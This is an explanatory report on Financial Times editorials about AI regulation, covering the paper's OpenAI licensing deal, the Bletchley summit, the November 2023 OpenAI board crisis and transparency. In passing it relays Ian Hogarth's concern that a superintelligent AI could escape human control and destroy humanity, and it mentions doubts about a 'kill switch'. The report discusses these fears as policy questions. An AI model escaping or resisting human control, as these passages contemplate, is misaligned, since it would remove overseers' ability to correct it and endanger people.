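# The FT View: Financial Times editorials on AI regulation and AI labs

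## What The FT View is and whose opinion it gives

The FT View is the unsigned editorial column of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. It gives the newspaper's own opinion and appears in the name of the editorial board, a group of senior journalists at the paper. Since 2023 the board has used the column to take positions on artificial intelligence (AI), including on how governments should regulate it, on the crisis at the AI company OpenAI in November 2023, and on who should pay for the writing used to train AI models.

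AI is a small part of what the board writes about. Over six days in late November 2025, it published at least five editorials: two on the British budget, and one each on the UN climate summit, ransom payments to hackers and an American peace plan for Ukraine. If the board goes a few months without an editorial on AI, it is probably just writing about other subjects.

### The board, the editor and the owner

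The FT does not seem to publish a full list of the board's members, so most of the public information comes from biographies of individual journalists. An OECD speaker profile describes Katie Martin, who writes a weekly column on markets, as a member of the board. Oak Lawn Library Friends' *Philip Stephens*, an older biography, says Stephens directed the board while he was also the paper's chief political commentator and wrote a weekly column. Kyiv Post's *Edward Luce*, another old profile, says Luce wrote both a signed Washington column and the FT's leaders on American politics and the economy.

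Luce's double job is weak evidence that a specialist drafts the editorial on his or her subject and the FT publishes it as the view of the whole paper. The FT appears to have said little in public about how the board decides on a position, or what happens when members disagree. Some other newspapers have explained more. The Boston Globe's *What is an Editorial*, a page from some years ago, describes a board of eight people, each with a field of expertise, who met daily to set priorities and often took briefings together before reaching a position. The Globe's publisher could veto an editorial.

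The FT may work in much the same way, but a publisher's veto would be hard to reconcile with its own rules. The *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) calls it essential that the paper's journalists be free, and be seen to be free, from "proprietorial interference in editorial content". The proprietor is Nikkei, a private Japanese media company that bought the FT in 2015. At the time, more than 200 FT journalists signed a statement to Nikkei, according to Press Gazette, a news trade publication that obtained it. They noted Nikkei's public promise that the paper would keep complete editorial independence, and asked it to secure their existing freedoms. Roula Khalaf, a former foreign editor who joined the FT in 1995, has edited the paper since 2020. She had been deputy editor for the previous four years, according to CCFGB's *Roula Khalaf*.

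The editorials are unsigned, so readers cannot tell which board member drafted one on AI, how well that person knows the field, or whether the board was close to unanimous. They can assume that a person wrote it, because by default the code forbids FT journalists to write article text with generative AI. Any exception must be approved by an internal panel and recorded in a register.

The FT had 1.62 million paying readers in 2025, of whom 1.47 million were digital subscribers, according to *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). By September 2026 the FT put the total at 1.9 million. These figures are for the whole newspaper, and presumably only a fraction of these readers open the editorials.

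### Lex, columnists and guest writers

Most of the opinion in the FT is not the paper's own. Lex, which InPublishing calls the paper's flagship column, comments on companies and their finances. Staff columnists write under their own names, and outsiders contribute guest articles. The FT has adopted press standards into its code that require it to distinguish comment from fact, but this rule does not help readers identify whose opinion an article gives.

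OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he had his job back within a week. During those days the FT ran at least three opinion pieces about the crisis. None of them gives the newspaper's view, though readers could easily think they do.

The first was a Lex note, the Financial Times' *OpenAI/Microsoft*, written before Altman returned. It is about money and barely discusses whether AI is dangerous. OpenAI had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86bn, and Lex compared the damage with WeWork's collapsed listing and the halted flotation of the Chinese fintech company Ant. Lex said OpenAI's case was different because the people who did the damage had no financial interest in the company. Its board controlled a non-profit with a duty to humanity and none to shareholders. Lex concluded that the balance of power did not favour OpenAI, since Microsoft,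 its biggest investor, already held a licence to its technology and supplied the computing power the loss-making company needed.

The founder of Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups, wrote a Financial Times column once Altman was set to return to OpenAI. He conceded that having a non-profit board oversee a commercial business had failed badly. But he thought it would be a "tragic mistake" to stop trying to hold the heads of leading AI companies to account, since even they, including Altman, accept that the technology carries potentially catastrophic risks. He cited corporate America's record of overly powerful chief executives and compliant boards, and he doubted that OpenAI still had a working "kill switch".

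A guest article by a technology analyst, *The 'AI doomers' have lost this battle*, came out at about the same time and leaned the other way. The analyst argued that nobody has a good enough theory of artificial general intelligence (a machine roughly matching human intelligence) to tell how far off it is, so people discussing the risk end up searching for metaphors. He thought the people who fear it were sincere, but said the directors who removed Altman "did not know how power works". He argued that they had sped up what they wanted to slow, because OpenAI's business customers were now scrambling for alternatives, including open-source projects that no single company controls.

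Quoting the analyst as "the FT" would credit the newspaper with one outside writer's scepticism about AI risk, and quoting the Sifted column the same way would credit it with nearly the opposite view. Only the board's own editorial on the affair gives the paper's position. Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, likewise speaks for himself in his 2026 columns on AI. Staff writers' views are easier to mistake for the paper's, because people like Martin and Luce have worked on both editorials and signed columns. A column by a board member is some evidence of what that member thinks, but poor evidence of what the board agreed.

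### The FT's own interest: the agreement with OpenAI

The FT also does business with a company its editorial board writes about. On 29 April 2024 it announced a licensing agreement and partnership with OpenAI, and OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024) reproduces the announcement. ChatGPT users would see attributed summaries, quotations and links to FT articles in answer to relevant questions, and the two companies would develop AI products for FT readers. FT journalism would also help improve OpenAI's models. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* explains that this means OpenAI gets articles from both sides of the paywall to train on. The FT also pays OpenAI as a customer, having bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, for all its employees earlier in 2024.

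Neither side disclosed the price or the length of the deal, as Mobile World Live noted at the time. According to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1m and $5m a year in 2024, while News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and The Times, reportedly got more than $250m over five years. If the FT received $5m a year, or about £4m, the fee would be less than 1% of the group's 2024 revenue of £540m. If the licence also cost the FT almost nothing to supply, the fee would be roughly a tenth of that year's operating profit, which Press Gazette's *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to 540m for 2024* puts at £42.2m. Even a fee at the top of the ordinary range would therefore be small next to subscriptions, but large enough for managers to care about.

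Other AI deals followed:

- In August 2024 the FT agreed to license its content to ProRata.ai, a start-up that tries to measure how much each publisher contributes to an AI answer and promised to share half its subscription revenue accordingly.
- In October 2024 Microsoft named it as a partner for Copilot Daily, an AI-written summary of the news.
- In February 2026 it joined a Google pilot for news publishers, which Google presents as an extension of existing partnerships and does not call licensing.

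The FT also sells access to its articles to companies that run private AI systems. Matt Rogerson, the FT's director of global public policy, discussed these sales in Digiday's *'The net is tightening' on AI scraping* in January 2026. According to Digiday, the FT's only agreement with a maker of a consumer chatbot model at the time was still the one with OpenAI.

At least one editorial discloses this interest. *AI copyright wars need a market solution* appeared in early 2025, the week after the British government closed a consultation on copyright and AI. The government favoured letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The board called that a mistake because it would overturn a centuries-old default that nobody may profit from another's intellectual property without permission, and because the systems for processing opt-outs were patchy. It wanted a market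 in training licences, in which creators consent and get paid, and AI companies get good data without lawsuits. It mentioned that many creative businesses, "including this newspaper", had already struck licensing deals with AI companies. That disclosure is fair as far as it goes, but it does not name OpenAI, and it serves partly as an example of the policy the board recommends.

The board's position also matches the company's lobbying. On 4 February 2025 Rogerson gave evidence to two parliamentary committees, and *FT policy chief warns MPs watered-down copyright regime for AI is 'huge mistake'* (Maher, 2025) reports his case against the same opt-out. A few weeks later the editorial gave the same verdict in almost the same word. This does not show that the business side dictated the editorial, since the board gave reasons that can be judged on their merits, and artists, musicians and much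 of the media were making the same complaint. But the FT earns money from the kind of market it was asking governments to support, which is a reason to read its copyright editorials with that interest in mind.

The deal is much less helpful for judging editorials on safety and regulation. Those from 2023, including the one on the OpenAI crisis, came out before the agreement, although they may have overlapped with the talks, since the announcement does not say when those began. It is not obvious how the FT's commercial interests would influence later editorials. The FT earns money from OpenAI and buys its software, so it might want the company to prosper. But it is also a publisher with copyrights to protect and a grievance against the industry, so it might well want AI companies under tighter rules. In an interview with Digiday, Rogerson said the data OpenAI shares with the FT is useful,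 but also looked forward to a time when models would no longer be "judged on how much they can steal".

The code's rules on conflicts of interest apply to individuals, who may not have commercial relationships with the organisations they report on and must register their investments. None of its eleven sections covers what the board should disclose about the company's own contracts. Showing that the deal had softened the board's view of OpenAI would require comparable editorials from before and after April 2024, and too few are open to readers for a meaningful comparison.

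### Finding the editorials and confirming who wrote them

The FT keeps most of its articles behind a paywall, and its efforts to block AI companies make them even harder to find. Particle.news' *Publishers Curb Internet Archive Access to Thwart AI Scraping* reports that the FT blocks bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Internet Archive. It also cites Rogerson as saying that usually only unpaywalled FT articles reach the Archive's Wayback Machine, the main public store of old web pages.

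Foreign partners print FT editorials in translation, often with a label that shows whose opinion they are. The Slovak business daily Hospodárske noviny credits them to "Redakčná rada FT", the FT editorial board. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, uses the Arabic equivalent, "هيئة تحرير صحيفة «فاينانشال تايمز»". FT中文网, the FT's Chinese-language site, may add the tag 社评, meaning editorial.

Copies of FT editorials don't always carry the label that identifies them. The bilingual version of the copyright editorial on the Chinese site has it, but an English-only copy on the same site has neither label nor byline, so a reader could mistake it for a guest article. Copies on other websites can have the same problem. One reprint of the Lex note on OpenAI can be identified only by its last line, which invites readers to sign up for alerts about Lex articles. Guest articles are easier to recognize because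 the FT normally introduces their writers with a line beginning "The writer is".

Circulating copies of the board's three main AI editorials from 2023 and 2024 have no byline, so attributing them to the board requires outside confirmation, such as a translation under the board's name or a listing of its articles. The phrase "this newspaper" is weak evidence, because leader writers use it to refer to the FT but a columnist could too.

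The editorials available outside the paywall are also an odd sample, since they are the ones that foreign editors chose to translate or other sites happened to copy. If a search finds no editorial on an event, the board may have ignored the event, or it may have written one that only subscribers can read.

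## The case for regulation and the Bletchley summit, 2023

The Financial Times editorial board wanted AI companies to take regulation seriously well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In its 2016 editorial *人工智能需要理性监管* ("AI needs rational regulation"), it complained that the technology industry too often treated the worries of politicians and regulators as a threat to brush aside. The board was mainly advising companies then, but by 2023 it was proposing a scheme to governments.

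It set out the scheme in *AI needs superintelligent regulation*, which the website Today in the Markets reposted. The editorial probably came out between 8 and 14 May 2023, because the board says the White House summoned the heads of the biggest AI companies "last week", and that meeting was on 4 May. The news and opinion aggregator AllSides (2023) listed it as an opinion piece on 17 May.

### Regulation as protection against a backlash

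Machine learning was already helping to diagnose diseases, speed up research, raise productivity and save electricity on power grids, but the board thought a public backlash could put those gains at risk. It thought this danger was growing because abuses were multiplying. It concluded that governments must move fast and regulate "appropriately and proportionately", and compared regulation to brakes, which let a car take corners faster.

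Someone with no fear of AI could accept this argument, which is probably part of its appeal to a business newspaper. But it depends on rules calming the public, and the board gives no evidence that they would. The argument also works best for harms that people notice, because a harm that stays hidden or arrives all at once causes no backlash beforehand to push governments into acting.

The board names unfair discrimination, disinformation and fraud as abuses, and cites a warning about them from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. Hinton had recently told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, and an essay in the FT had quoted him on this a month before the editorial. But the editorial does not mention extinction, loss of control over AI systems or terrorists using them to design weapons. The board may have found these risks too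 speculative, or it may have wanted to make a case that didn't depend on them.

The board then recommends three steps:

- AI companies should agree on common principles of transparency, accountability and fairness, and put them into practice. For example, they should never pass off a chatbot as a human.
- Existing regulators should change their rules to cover the risks AI adds. The board lists employment law, financial and consumer markets, competition, data protection, privacy and human rights.
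- Government agencies and universities should build up their own technical expertise, to reduce the risk of "industrial capture", in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

Changing existing rules is probably the most useful of these against the harms the board names. It is already illegal to commit fraud or to use a hiring algorithm that discriminates against women, and there is usually someone to enforce those laws. Disinformation is harder to address because a lot of it is legal and none of the listed regulators is clearly responsible for it.

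The board worries about regulatory capture, but it also wants companies to help governments and civil rights groups write the rules. Later that year, MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park* summarised an argument by the Observer columnist John Naughton that big technology companies were asking for regulation to shape it and protect their dominance. Public expertise would help counter this, but it takes years to build, and the board wanted governments to move quickly.

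### Pre-approval and governance by accident

Beyond these steps, the board asked governments to consider two regulatory regimes.

Under pre-approval, a regulator would have to clear algorithms for "a few critical, life-and-death areas" such as healthcare, the courts and the military before anyone could use them. The board's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which screens medicines before companies may sell them. A drug maker runs trials and submits the results, and the agency decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular use.

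The FT's editorial board calls aviation's way of handling faults "governance by accident". Companies can put a product into use, but once a fault is detected, the authorities can order changes from every manufacturer and airline. The board admits that the name sounds alarming, but says the method has worked extremely well for air safety over several decades. It suggests something similar for consumer-facing AI, such as self-driving cars. The example is odd because self-driving cars can kill people, so the board can't have been sorting uses purely by whether lives are at stake.

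Under pre-approval, the developer of a program that looks for breast cancer in biopsy images would test it on images from patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, count the missed tumours and false alarms, and send the results to the regulator. This works fairly well because the program does one task and there is usually a right answer to check it against. The drawback is that patients have to wait for a tool that might have caught their cancer.

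Under governance by accident, hospitals could use the program immediately. Suppose it misses tumours in samples that one laboratory prepares in an unusual way. Nobody finds out until some of those patients come back with advanced cancer and a doctor connects their cases to the software. The regulator can then make every developer check for the same flaw, which is valuable if rival programs were trained on similar images. But the check comes too late for the patients whose tumours were missed, so the board seems right to put healthcare under pre-approval.

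A general chatbot is much harder to classify. People use the same one to draft letters, write code and ask whether to see a doctor about a lump. If the regulator approves only the version a hospital installs, patients can still ask the same model at home. If it has to approve the underlying model, it must test for uses that nobody has listed, and its work is no longer limited to the "few critical areas".

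Regulating in response to accidents suits chatbots better than aircraft in one respect. If users discover that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the company can often correct it on its own servers much faster than an airline can refit a fleet, and the regulator can make competitors look for the same flaw. This doesn't work for models that people have downloaded to their own machines, because the developer can't recall those copies.

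The bigger problem is that we can learn from accidents only if investigators can trace them and society can survive them. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and the flight recorder. The board itself writes that AI can be used in "diffuse, invisible and ubiquitous ways", which would make accidents hard to notice. An applicant rejected by a biased algorithm may never learn why. A fake news story doesn't show which model wrote it. Duties to keep logs and report incidents would help, but the board doesn't mention them.

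Some failures might also do too much harm for regulators to wait and learn from them. According to the UK government's summary of a discussion at the Bletchley summit that November, participants thought GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and they expected the risk to grow. If they were right, it would be a bad plan to wait for the first serious attack before changing the rules.

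Aviation authorities learn from accidents, but they also certify each new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. The industry's safety record is therefore evidence for combining the two, but it doesn't show much about how well learning from accidents would work alone. Like the FT's editorial board, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) saw something to copy in aviation, and pointed to the international aviation safety process as an example of pragmatic institutional design.

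Other writers wanted checks on models rather than on their uses. The signed Financial Times article *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI* used the same comparison with medicines to argue that governments should require safety tests of large language models. Anderljung and Korinek argued in Lawfare in January 2024 that the hard problems come from generally capable models. A commentary from the University of Cambridge added that regulators should step in at each stage of development, as they do with medicines, because models can show unexpected abilities months after release. On that view, even a strict test on the day of release is not enough, because some dangers arise earlier and others later.

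The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* makes a reasonable case for focusing on uses, as the board did. It argues that rules for applications address real harms and make the people most responsible for those harms directly liable. Such rules also leave researchers free to share models, which can help outsiders find faults. But technology companies mostly preferred rules for specific applications too, according to MoneyWeek, and that position was becoming harder to defend as the models improved.

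The board partly anticipated these objections, saying that neither regime alone is "adequate for the size of the challenge". This is fair, so the gaps in each regime don't refute the proposal. But the two regimes together still don't cover general-purpose models. These models are too broad for a list of critical uses, and some of their possible harms are too hidden or too severe to learn from afterwards. The board offers only existing regulators and voluntary principles to cover them.

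### Ian Hogarth and the call for a pause

In late March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people soon signed it, including Elon Musk. The Financial Times addressed the proposal in one sentence of a May editorial: "pauses are pointless unless clearer governance regimes can be put in place."

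The board's objection to a pause seems to be that companies would resume the race after six months under the same rules. It doesn't argue that a pause would do harm, or that AI is too safe to need one, so its position is less hostile to a pause than it first sounds. Supporters could reply that a pause would provide time to write better rules, so the disagreement is partly about whether the pause or the rules have to come first.

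*We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a signed essay by Ian Hogarth, appeared in the FT's magazine in April 2023. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including a small stake in Anthropic, and had also signed the letter.

Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously and can transform the world around it. He thought it could escape human control and perhaps destroy humanity, and he didn't think the companies trying to build it knew how to do so safely. Part of his evidence was that in 2021 fewer than 100 researchers at the main laboratories worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Alignment researchers made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and about 7% at OpenAI.

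Like the board, Hogarth proposed two regimes, one of which was FDA-style approval. This was the board's stricter regime, reserved for a few critical uses, but Hogarth's milder one, suitable for narrowly useful AI. He wanted attempts to build God-like AI to be treated as gain-of-function research is, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and which governments have at times halted. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would do this work only in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could leave for commercial use until it was provably safe. His real-world precedent was Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva.

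The board's objection to pauses is therefore stronger against the open letter than against Hogarth, who saw a pause as a first step and described a governance regime to follow it, starting with government control over access to the most advanced chips. It is unclear whether anyone could have built that regime, since it needed the US, China and competing companies to cooperate. Hogarth expected the race to continue until a catastrophe made governments act. He feared this kind of governance by accident, while the board proposed it as policy.

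The board wrote only about present harms. Hogarth wrote about chatbot users in distress, scams and misinformation as well as extinction, and argued that society should deal with present and future harms at the same time.

### The Bletchley summit

Britain soon made Hogarth chair of its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team set up to evaluate the most advanced models. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI safety institute.

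The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. About 100 people attended, including representatives of 28 countries, the EU and the UN, and executives of leading AI companies, according to the law firm White & Case (2023). All the governments present, including those of the US and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They affirmed that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. In its statement as chair, the UK government conceded that one summit could not resolve the challenges and looked ahead to further meetings in South Korea and France.

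A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies to cooperate on testing models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, and Time's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* noted that it lacked detail. At the summit, the US announced its own AI safety institute, which would work with the British one, as Meyer (2023) reported in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*.

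No FT View editorial devoted to the summit seems to be available outside the paywall. John Thornhill called the summit "worthy but toothless" in a signed column, and GRIP's *What we talk about when we talk about AI* cites "US upstages Sunak with AI regulation plan", which is a news report.

The summit partly matched what the board had asked for in May, though this is the report's comparison and not the board's own verdict. The new institutes come close to its request for more expertise inside government. The testing agreement resembles pre-approval, but it gave governments early access to models without the power to block them. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, rejected the board's demand for speed. When he announced the British institute, he asked how anyone could draft sensible laws for a technology that nobody fully understood, according to Computer Weekly. The board had wanted governments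 to build their understanding and change the rules at the same time.

President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, was closer to the FT's proposal. MoneyWeek reported that it directed 25 federal agencies and departments, in areas from housing to health, to write standards for AI. The order covered privacy, competition and algorithmic discrimination, and required testing and reporting from the makers of the most powerful models.

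The summit gave more attention to extreme risks than the board had in May. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it brought long-term risks to the forefront, although Sunak said the British institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Other newspapers wrote about both immediate and extreme risks. The Independent's *The AI summit was a good first step* (2023) welcomed the declaration as a diplomatic breakthrough, then warned of deepfakes and sophisticated fake news in the British general election due the following year. The Irish Times (2023), in an editorial a few days later, discussed urgent problems alongside existential ones and was suspicious of the big technology companies' motives.

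## The OpenAI board crisis and the demand for openness, November 2023 to 2024

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in a video call. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. By Monday afternoon Microsoft had moved to create a research division for Altman and Brockman, and more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

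By Tuesday night Altman was set to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Making Sense of OpenAI, Sam Altman and the Non-profit Board* explains that, in return, he and Brockman gave up their board seats and the old directors secured a formal investigation into the dismissal.

The FT's editorial board published *OpenAI's turbulent weekend* before the crisis was resolved. The editorial probably dates from Monday 20 November, because it reports that just over 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the staff letter and that Altman was heading to Microsoft.

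### What the editorial board blamed

The FT accepted that the directors "may well have had good reasons" to dismiss Altman. It thought his plan for an AI chip business raised an obvious conflict of interest. But it criticised the directors for explaining so little to OpenAI's employees, its investors and Microsoft.

This criticism has held up well. Platformer thought the directors' silence had made Altman the hero. Even after he returned, The Lex Newsletter found it "incredible" that outsiders didn't know why he had been sacked. Like the Lex column, the newsletter doesn't speak for the newspaper.

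The editorial board also blamed OpenAI's structure. The founders set up a non-profit in 2015 because they didn't want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence and saw no feasible way to start a government project. Training large models turned out to cost more than donors would give, so they added a commercial arm that could take investors' money. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that these investors had no seat on the board. The directors would also decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Microsoft's licence didn't cover.

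The editorial board said this hybrid caused tension between two "tribes", a word it took from Altman. The safety tribe, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wanted to release AI carefully, while the commercial tribe wanted to speed up after ChatGPT's success.

OpenAI's structure probably explains the dispute better than it explains why the directors lost. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive and used it. They lost because the staff were ready to quit and Microsoft was ready to hire them, and it is hard to see what charter clause would have prevented that.

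### Safety or honesty

OpenAI's executives denied almost immediately that safety was the cause. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on the Saturday that the decision had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Shear said the directors hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. But neither man had taken part in the decision, and Sutskever, who had, told staff it was necessary to make sure that OpenAI's AGI "benefits all of humanity". The outside review, which finished in 2024, supported the executives' account. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

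Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission went to trial in Oakland, California. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", which he set out in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

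Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety directly. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, former director Tasha McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for an internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo before launch. The article also says the directors learned that Altman had misled one of them about whether McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner, a fellow director who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. It adds that he hadn't told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

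Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The court never decided whose account was true, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The testimony also came out in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who runs a competing AI company.

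Still, several senior people gave similar accounts under oath, which is decent evidence that the directors had serious reasons, as the editorial board had allowed. The picture of two tribes looks less accurate. Murati ran the company's technology and briefly its whole business, so she is an unlikely member of a safety faction. If more than 95% of about 770 employees signed the letter, fewer than 40 held out, and the signatories must have included many people who worked on safety. Some of them may have been thinking of the share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Sutskever changed sides within days because he feared the company would collapse. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* criticised commentators at the time for turning a failure of governance into a fight between doomers and greedy capitalists.

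There was a real disagreement about speed. OpenAI's release of customisable chatbots that November reportedly infuriated Sutskever, and McCauley testified that she doubted the non-profit's oversight just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", as quoted by Piedmont Exedra. But honesty and safety are compatible explanations for the crisis. The AI critic Gary Marcus saw an obvious connection: "if Altman can't be trusted, safety could become a serious issue." OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them what the company was about to release. If they couldn't believe him, they couldn't judge whether it was safe, whatever his views on speed.

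### From self-government to government

No editorial on Altman's return or on OpenAI's later changes of structure seems to be available outside the paywall.

OpenAI kept a version of its hybrid structure. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain think the outcome contradicts OpenAI's charitable purpose, but call it a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

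The new powers may be weaker in practice than on paper, though outsiders cannot tell. Many directors sit on both boards, and the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker notes. One critic in Common Dreams expects the foundation to leave its powers "dormant". Investors have the opposite worry. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, warns that "mission" directors answer to nobody and may sacrifice shareholders' money without helping humanity. The critics' fear seems better founded, because in November 2023 the directors used the strongest power a board has, dismissing the chief executive, and most of them lost their seats.

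The editorial board looked outside the company for remedies, hoping the British and American AI safety institutes would soon be running. That was sensible but only loosely connected to the crisis, since an institute that tests models can't tell whether a chief executive is misleading the directors.

The FT also wrote, without endorsing the idea, that the debacle "amplifies the calls" for AGI research to take place only at an international, non-commercial institute like Cern. Such an institute would deal with both problems the FT had found in OpenAI, because governments would fund it and nobody would have a product to sell. But making it the only place for AGI research would require governments to forbid some of the world's most valuable companies from continuing their main work, a difficulty Cern doesn't face because it has no commercial rivals. The institute's director and governing council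 could also fall out, just as OpenAI's did, and there would be no competing laboratory to turn to.

Altman has since discussed something similar. In October 2026 he described three options to staff, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays a report by The Information:

- an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would let companies keep developing AI but inspect them once their models reached certain capabilities
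- a merger of the leading laboratories
- one company getting far enough ahead to stop the rest

Of the options, the merger is most like Cern. Altman preferred the regulator and rejected the third option, but he said OpenAI could not risk falling behind while everyone tried to agree.

The editorial ends by warning that developers who cannot govern themselves "should expect to be governed". Governments have only partly followed through. The EU passed its AI Act, but in the US the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026 that leaves audits to their own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions under it. The editorial board had presented government control as something that badly run companies would bring on themselves, but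 by the end of 2026 AI companies were asking for it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

### "AI should not be a black box"

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and so did Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on steering very powerful AI. Leike said the company's leaders had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Goldman (2024) recalled in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the staff had looked completely united behind Altman six months earlier.

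The editorial board responded, probably at the end of that month, with *AI should not be a black box*. It argued that AI companies had become too opaque for society to set the right course, and it noted that OpenAI's new security committee would report to the same leaders Leike had criticised. The board wanted regulators to demand that companies reveal the data a model was trained on (input transparency) and how the model is designed (model transparency).

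Input transparency has the clearer benefits. Researchers who know that a medical model was trained mostly on men's records know to check its advice to women. Writers and artists can also find out whether a company used their work. The editorial doesn't mention that the FT had an interest in this, having announced its licensing agreement with OpenAI a month earlier.

Model transparency would help less than the Financial Times suggests. The paper wrote that it is difficult to rate a model's outputs, limits and biases without understanding how the model functions. But publishing a model's design would do little to explain why it gives a particular answer, because that depends on billions of numbers set during training, which even the developers struggle to interpret. Outsiders can also learn a lot about a model's biases without seeing its design, by asking it thousands of questions.

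Neither kind of disclosure would have revealed what Leike was complaining about. For that, outsiders would need to know how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers, what its tests found, and who overruled whom before a launch. *Scarlett Johansson is right* (Thornhill, 2024), a signed FT column from the same month, came closer to asking for this when it urged governments to investigate the corporate structures behind the models.

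The FT welcomed the Bletchley summit, President Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act, but thought they relied too much on safety tests. It argued that most experts work for the companies and that the technology changes too quickly for periodic tests to be enough. The second point is a good one, since a company can update a model the week after a government tests it. But the shortage of experts outside the companies is a problem for disclosure too, because a regulator needs experts to make sense of a list of training data. Tests can also catch dangerous abilities that nobody would predict from the data or the design, so governments need both tests and disclosure.

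### The Stanford index

The editorial board cited a Stanford University index as evidence that companies were too secretive. The index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour. The first edition, in October 2023, covered 10 developers and gave them an average of 37 out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta's Llama 2 scored highest with 54, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 48.

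By the time of the editorial, the average score had risen to 58 across 14 developers, though OpenAI had gained only one point. The editorial board was right that companies published less than they had before ChatGPT, but by this measure most had recently become more open.

The improvement didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, puts the average at 40. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The editorial board had asked for input transparency, but companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power.

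Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored 13 companies, including newcomers such as xAI and DeepSeek. But Meta and Mistral were also in the earlier edition, and drops as large as theirs are hard to explain by stricter scoring alone. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can meet the standard. However, IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, and probably gives away less by being open.

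### Does openness make innovation faster and safer?

The editorial board expected companies to object that transparency would slow innovation and make them less competitive. It replied that AI had advanced through shared research, and that a return to the old norms would bring "more rapid, but safer, innovation".

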